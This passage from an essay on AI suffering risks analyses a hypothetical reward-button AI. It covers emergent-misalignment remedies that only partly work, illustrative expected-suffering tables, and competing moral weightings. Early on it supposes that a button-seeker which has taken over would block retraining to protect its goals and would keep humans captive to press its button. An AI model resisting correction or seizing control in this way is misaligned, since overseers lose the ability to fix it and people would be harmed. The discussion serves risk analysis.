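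It is also uncertain how easily developers can remove the hostility. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work by Dubiński and others on three remedies that companies use. All three reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but particular triggers, including entirely harmless prompts, still produced some misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping the training early removed the problem in one model and only suppressed it in another. A developer who saw only good answers couldn't be sure which had happened. While people control the training, they can keep looking for triggers and correcting what they find. A button-seeker that had taken over would have a strong reason to stop them, since more training might also change how much it wanted the button.

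## What can be said about the size of the tail in numbers?

The tail is the least likely and worst part of the range of possible outcomes. Experiments on language models don't measure how often a button-seeker would torture anyone, so any figure for the tail has to come from argument. When Byrnes called the s-risk "very low", he was judging how likely the AI was to cross a threshold. Skade was considering expected suffering, which also depends on how far past the threshold the outcome goes.

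### Probability and expected suffering

Suppose each possible outcome i has probability pᵢ and contains Sᵢ person-years of suffering. The chance of an s-risk is Σ pᵢ, added up over the outcomes above the threshold. Expected suffering is

Σ pᵢ × Sᵢ

added up over all outcomes. The probabilities in this table are purely illustrative.

| Outcome | Person-years of suffering | Probability | Expected person-years |
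|---|---|---|---|
| Captivity of everyone on Earth for 1,250 years | 10¹³ | 10% | 10¹² |
| Captivity of 10²³ people across the supercluster for a century | 10²⁵ | One in a million | 10¹⁹ |
| Utility inversion using the whole supercluster | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ | 10¹² |

Captivity on Earth is 100,000 times as likely as captivity across the supercluster, but it contributes a ten-millionth of the expected suffering. The total expected suffering is about 10¹⁹ person-years, almost three million times the combined years that all humans have lived so far.

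If an s-risk has to exceed the human total a thousandfold, captivity on Earth doesn't count, and the chance of an s-risk is about one in a million, which most people would call very low. If ten trillion person-years is enough, the chance is just over 10%. The expected suffering is the same under both definitions, so Byrnes and Skade could agree on every number in the table and still describe the danger in opposite terms.

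In the last row, the outcome is so large (10⁴⁰) that even a tiny probability of inversion adds a lot of expected suffering. At a probability of 10⁻²⁸, roughly the chance of tossing 93 heads in a row, inversion adds as much as a 10% chance of captivity on Earth. At one in a trillion, it would add a billion times as much as everything else in the table. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities.

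### How quickly the probability falls

Instead of choosing a probability for each outcome, we can ask how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get larger. Some s-risk researchers tentatively suggest a power law, because a few of the worst wars and epidemics may account for most of the deaths from such events. If the chance of at least 10¹³ person-years of suffering is 10%, a power law gives

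P(S > x) = 0.1 × (10¹³ / x)ᵃ

where a sets how quickly the probability falls.

| Value of a | Chance of exceeding 10⁴⁰ person-years | That chance × 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻²⁸ | 10¹² |
| 1.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.03 |

If a is 0.5, the far end of the tail matters vastly more than captivity on Earth, but if a is 1.5, it contributes less than two weeks of one person's life. To estimate a, we would need a record of past AI takeovers, and there haven't been any. A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape. An AI that never leaves Earth can hold only so many biological captives, while one that settles other stars can hold trillions of times more, so there may be little probability between those two scales.

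### Published estimates

A few people have published estimates for the worst outcomes of AI, but none of the following concerns a reward-button design.

*Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* reports estimates from a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, written with help from Rob Bensinger. Soares expects that a superintelligence without our ideal values would probably destroy humanity. Given such an AI, he puts a 90% chance on a universe that largely lacks conscious experience and a 10% chance on one that is good on balance. These off-the-cuff numbers leave no probability for a universe full of torture because he rounded anything under 0.5% to zero, including the chance of a future about as bad as physically possible. That is reasonable when forecasting likely outcomes, but it leaves out the tail. A 0.5% chance of 10²⁵ person-years comes to an expected 5 ×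 10²² person-years, which is 5,000 times the total in the first table.

Soares also doubts that many misaligned AIs would be conscious. This is some comfort if an AI fills the universe with machinery, but not if it needs humans to press its button, because humans are conscious. One reader of his essay disagreed and put the chance of a future worse than an empty universe at 30%, arguing that developers often train AIs towards targets that mean something to people but aren't what people really want. A human hand on a button is a good example of such a target.

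Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. Their claim covers suffering from many sources, including some that don't require an AI takeover, such as future societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. They support it with possible mechanisms and historical precedents. Better ships, for instance, made it possible to carry nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery. This is good evidence that new technology can increase suffering, but we can't turn it into a probability for something that has never happened.

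The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide rates the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. Citing Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), it gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be improbable: we have no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. The second reason is weaker evidence against captivity than against inversion, because an AI can hold people captive without wanting them to suffer.

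In an online discussion in 2017, an AI safety researcher guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the work available to reduce them was perhaps ten times less effective. If those guesses are right, work on s-risks does more good than work on existential risks only if an s-risk would be over 1,000 times worse.

These estimates can't be averaged, because they don't all start from the same assumptions or cover the same bad outcomes. Soares and the reader who disagreed with him both assume a misaligned superintelligence already exists, while the other writers don't. The closest thing to an estimate for the button itself is Byrnes's "very low", which he didn't turn into a number.

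### Should tiny probabilities count?

Choosing between designs based only on expected suffering can lead to some strange choices. Suppose one design is certain to hold everyone on Earth captive for 1,250 years, and another has a two-in-a-trillion chance of captivity across the supercluster and is otherwise harmless. The first has the lower expected suffering, at 10¹³ person-years against 2 × 10¹³, but almost everyone would choose the second. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override everything else.

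*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses one way to avoid fanaticism: holding that value has an upper limit. It writes the value of an outcome as f(Σ vᵢ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and f always increases but never passes a ceiling. On such a view, some chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice, however good the possible outcome.

An upper limit alone doesn't help with torture, since things could still get worse without end. We would also need a lower limit. For example, we could measure the badness of S person-years of suffering as

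1 − e^(−S/k)

with k set to 10¹³. Captivity on Earth then scores 0.63, and the two larger outcomes score almost exactly 1. After multiplying by the probabilities in the first table, captivity on Earth contributes 0.063, captivity across the supercluster 0.000001, and inversion 10⁻²⁸. The order of importance has reversed, and the likeliest outcome now accounts for nearly all the expected badness.

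But with a lower limit, how much new suffering matters depends on how much has already occurred. Wild vertebrates may have lived 5 × 10²⁰ animal-years. If each of those years counts for only a millionth of a captive's year, their past suffering equals 5 × 10¹⁴ captive-years, which is 50 times k. The total is then already so close to the limit that torturing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing. We could apply the limit only to suffering that our own actions add, but then an AI's last victim, who feels the same pain as its first, would still matter far less.

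Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. Which risks we ignore then depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance of mass captivity might consist of 10,000 different routes, each with a chance of one in ten billion. If we considered the routes separately, we would ignore them all, even though their combined probability is above the cut-off.

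A probability as low as 10⁻²⁸ is also hard to justify. Suppose a researcher has an argument that inversion is practically impossible and is 99.9999% sure that the argument is sound. Nobody could reasonably be much surer than that about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Suppose also that the chance of inversion is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. Then the overall chance is at least one in a billion, and the expected suffering is at least 10³¹ person-years.

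The same doubt applies to every other advanced AI, however, so it isn't a reason to single out the button. To compare two designs, we need only the difference

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Sᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i under one design and qᵢ its probability under the other. Any risk that both share cancels out. With outcomes as large as 10⁴⁰, though, a difference of 10⁻²⁸ in either direction still amounts to a trillion person-years, and we may not know which design has the higher probability.

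### Predicting which choice reduces the risk

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the probability of s-risks may depend heavily on things that people today can't foresee. We may therefore be unable to tell which actions reduce that probability, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

Suppose campaigners persuade a company to abandon its reward button. The company might then try to teach its AI human values and end up with a near miss. If the button had a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10²⁵ person-years of suffering and the new design had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the same amount, the campaign would multiply expected suffering by ten. The guide raises similar doubts about progress in AI alignment generally, because that progress could make near misses more likely or give a malevolent person control of a powerful system.

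One reply is to focus on persistent states, which the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. If we can make a better persistent state more likely than a worse one, we don't have to predict everything that happens afterwards. An AI that took over and protected its goals from change would create such a state, so developers who want to reduce s-risks could focus on what goals the AI has when it takes over.

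This reply is good when we understand how the goals differ. For example, we have a specific reason to think that an AI that needs humans to press its button is more likely to keep captives than one that accepts robots. The reply is weaker when we don't know how an AI's goals will generalise, which Byrnes himself thinks is the case for the button-seeker. The guide itself says that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to s-risks, or to stop the world from drifting into a bad one.

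Alternatively, we could leave the decision to future people, who will know more, and try to put them in a better position to prevent s-risks. This favours delaying irreversible steps, such as giving a button-seeker enough power to defend its button. But people could use the extra time badly, and the plan fails completely if an AI takes over before they act.

### How moral weights change the ranking

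People who agree on every probability could still rank designs differently, because they disagree about how much suffering matters compared with happiness. The next table compares three designs using invented numbers. A good future contains 10²⁵ happy person-years, a terrible one contains 10²⁵ person-years of suffering, and everyone dies quickly in the remaining cases.

| Design | Chance of a good future | Chance of a terrible future | Expected happy person-years | Expected person-years of suffering |
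|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button that a robot may press | 50% | One in a billion | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Button that a person must press | 50% | One in a million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ |
| AI aimed at human values | 70% | 0.1% | 7 × 10²⁴ | 10²² |

Let w be the number of happy years needed to make up for one year of suffering. Each design then scores

expected happy years − w × expected years of suffering.

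A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, sets w at 1 and chooses the AI aimed at human values. That AI remains the better choice until w reaches about 200, above which the button that a robot may press is better. One s-risk researcher has guessed that a person's practical priorities switch from creating good futures to preventing bad ones when w is very roughly 100, comparing extreme happiness with extreme suffering. His guess depends on how good he expects the future to be, and the switch in the table would come at 2,000 if the AI aimed at human values had only a 0.01% chance of a terrible future.

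People can reach the same ranking without giving suffering extra weight. According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral. The good future's 10²⁵ happy years then add no value, except for those lived by people who already exist. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, a 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of survival is worth 6.4 × 10¹⁰ years of life. The AI aimed at human values adds over 100 billion times as much expected suffering, so someone who accepts the Asymmetry would choose the button-seeking AI even with w = 1.

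For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture, only the last column matters. By that column alone, an AI certain to kill everyone within a day would be better than any of the three designs, because the victims would suffer for only about 22 million person-years. Few people would accept that conclusion, and even someone who prioritizes suffering may think that killing people violates their rights. Sotala and Gloor recommend that people with different values work together on measures that reduce either extinction risk or s-risk without increasing the other. In the table, ensuring that a robot's presses satisfy a button-seeker would be such a measure, because it cuts expected suffering by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the chance of a good future at 50%.

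Other people would ignore the suffering column. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats a quick extinction and a universe of torture as equal failures, so it also favours the AI aimed at human values. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule because futures may vary continuously in value. It gives the example of a society under a permanent dictator, which could be anywhere from maximally good to maximally bad, depending on what the dictator wanted.

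A capable AI would often have reason to make its captive pressers willing, perhaps with pleasant drugs. Suppose an AI with 10²³ captives were nine times as likely to keep them happy as to torture them. A classical utilitarian who valued any happy life would expect this to do more good than harm, and might therefore prefer the design that needs human pressers. If suffering counted more than nine times as much as happiness (w > 9), the expected harm would outweigh the good. Someone who valued freedom as well as pleasure might reject both futures.

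Sotala and Gloor also discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that could reassure a classical utilitarian. If future civilisations can produce intense pleasure as efficiently as intense suffering, even a slight preference for kindness could make total pleasure exceed total suffering. But they note that the argument may fail if a single ruler without compassion prevents anyone from creating that pleasure. A button-seeker that had taken over would be such a ruler unless happy people helped to get its button pressed.

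Many people aren't sure what w should be, and averaging can mislead them. Suppose someone thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or a million. The average is about 500,000, so they should choose the AI that seeks a button. But they could equally ask how much suffering one happy year makes up for. The answer is either one year or a millionth of a year, which averages to about half a year and implies a w of about 2, so they should choose the AI aimed at human values. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit.

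The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests looking for actions that seem good on many moral views. It observes that most views agree on preventing severe suffering but disagree about what makes a future good. The opposing argument is that people who are unsure should prevent extinction first, so that humanity survives to work out what matters. But survival only helps if people still control what happens next, and captives forced to press a button could reflect on ethics for centuries without being able to act on their conclusions.
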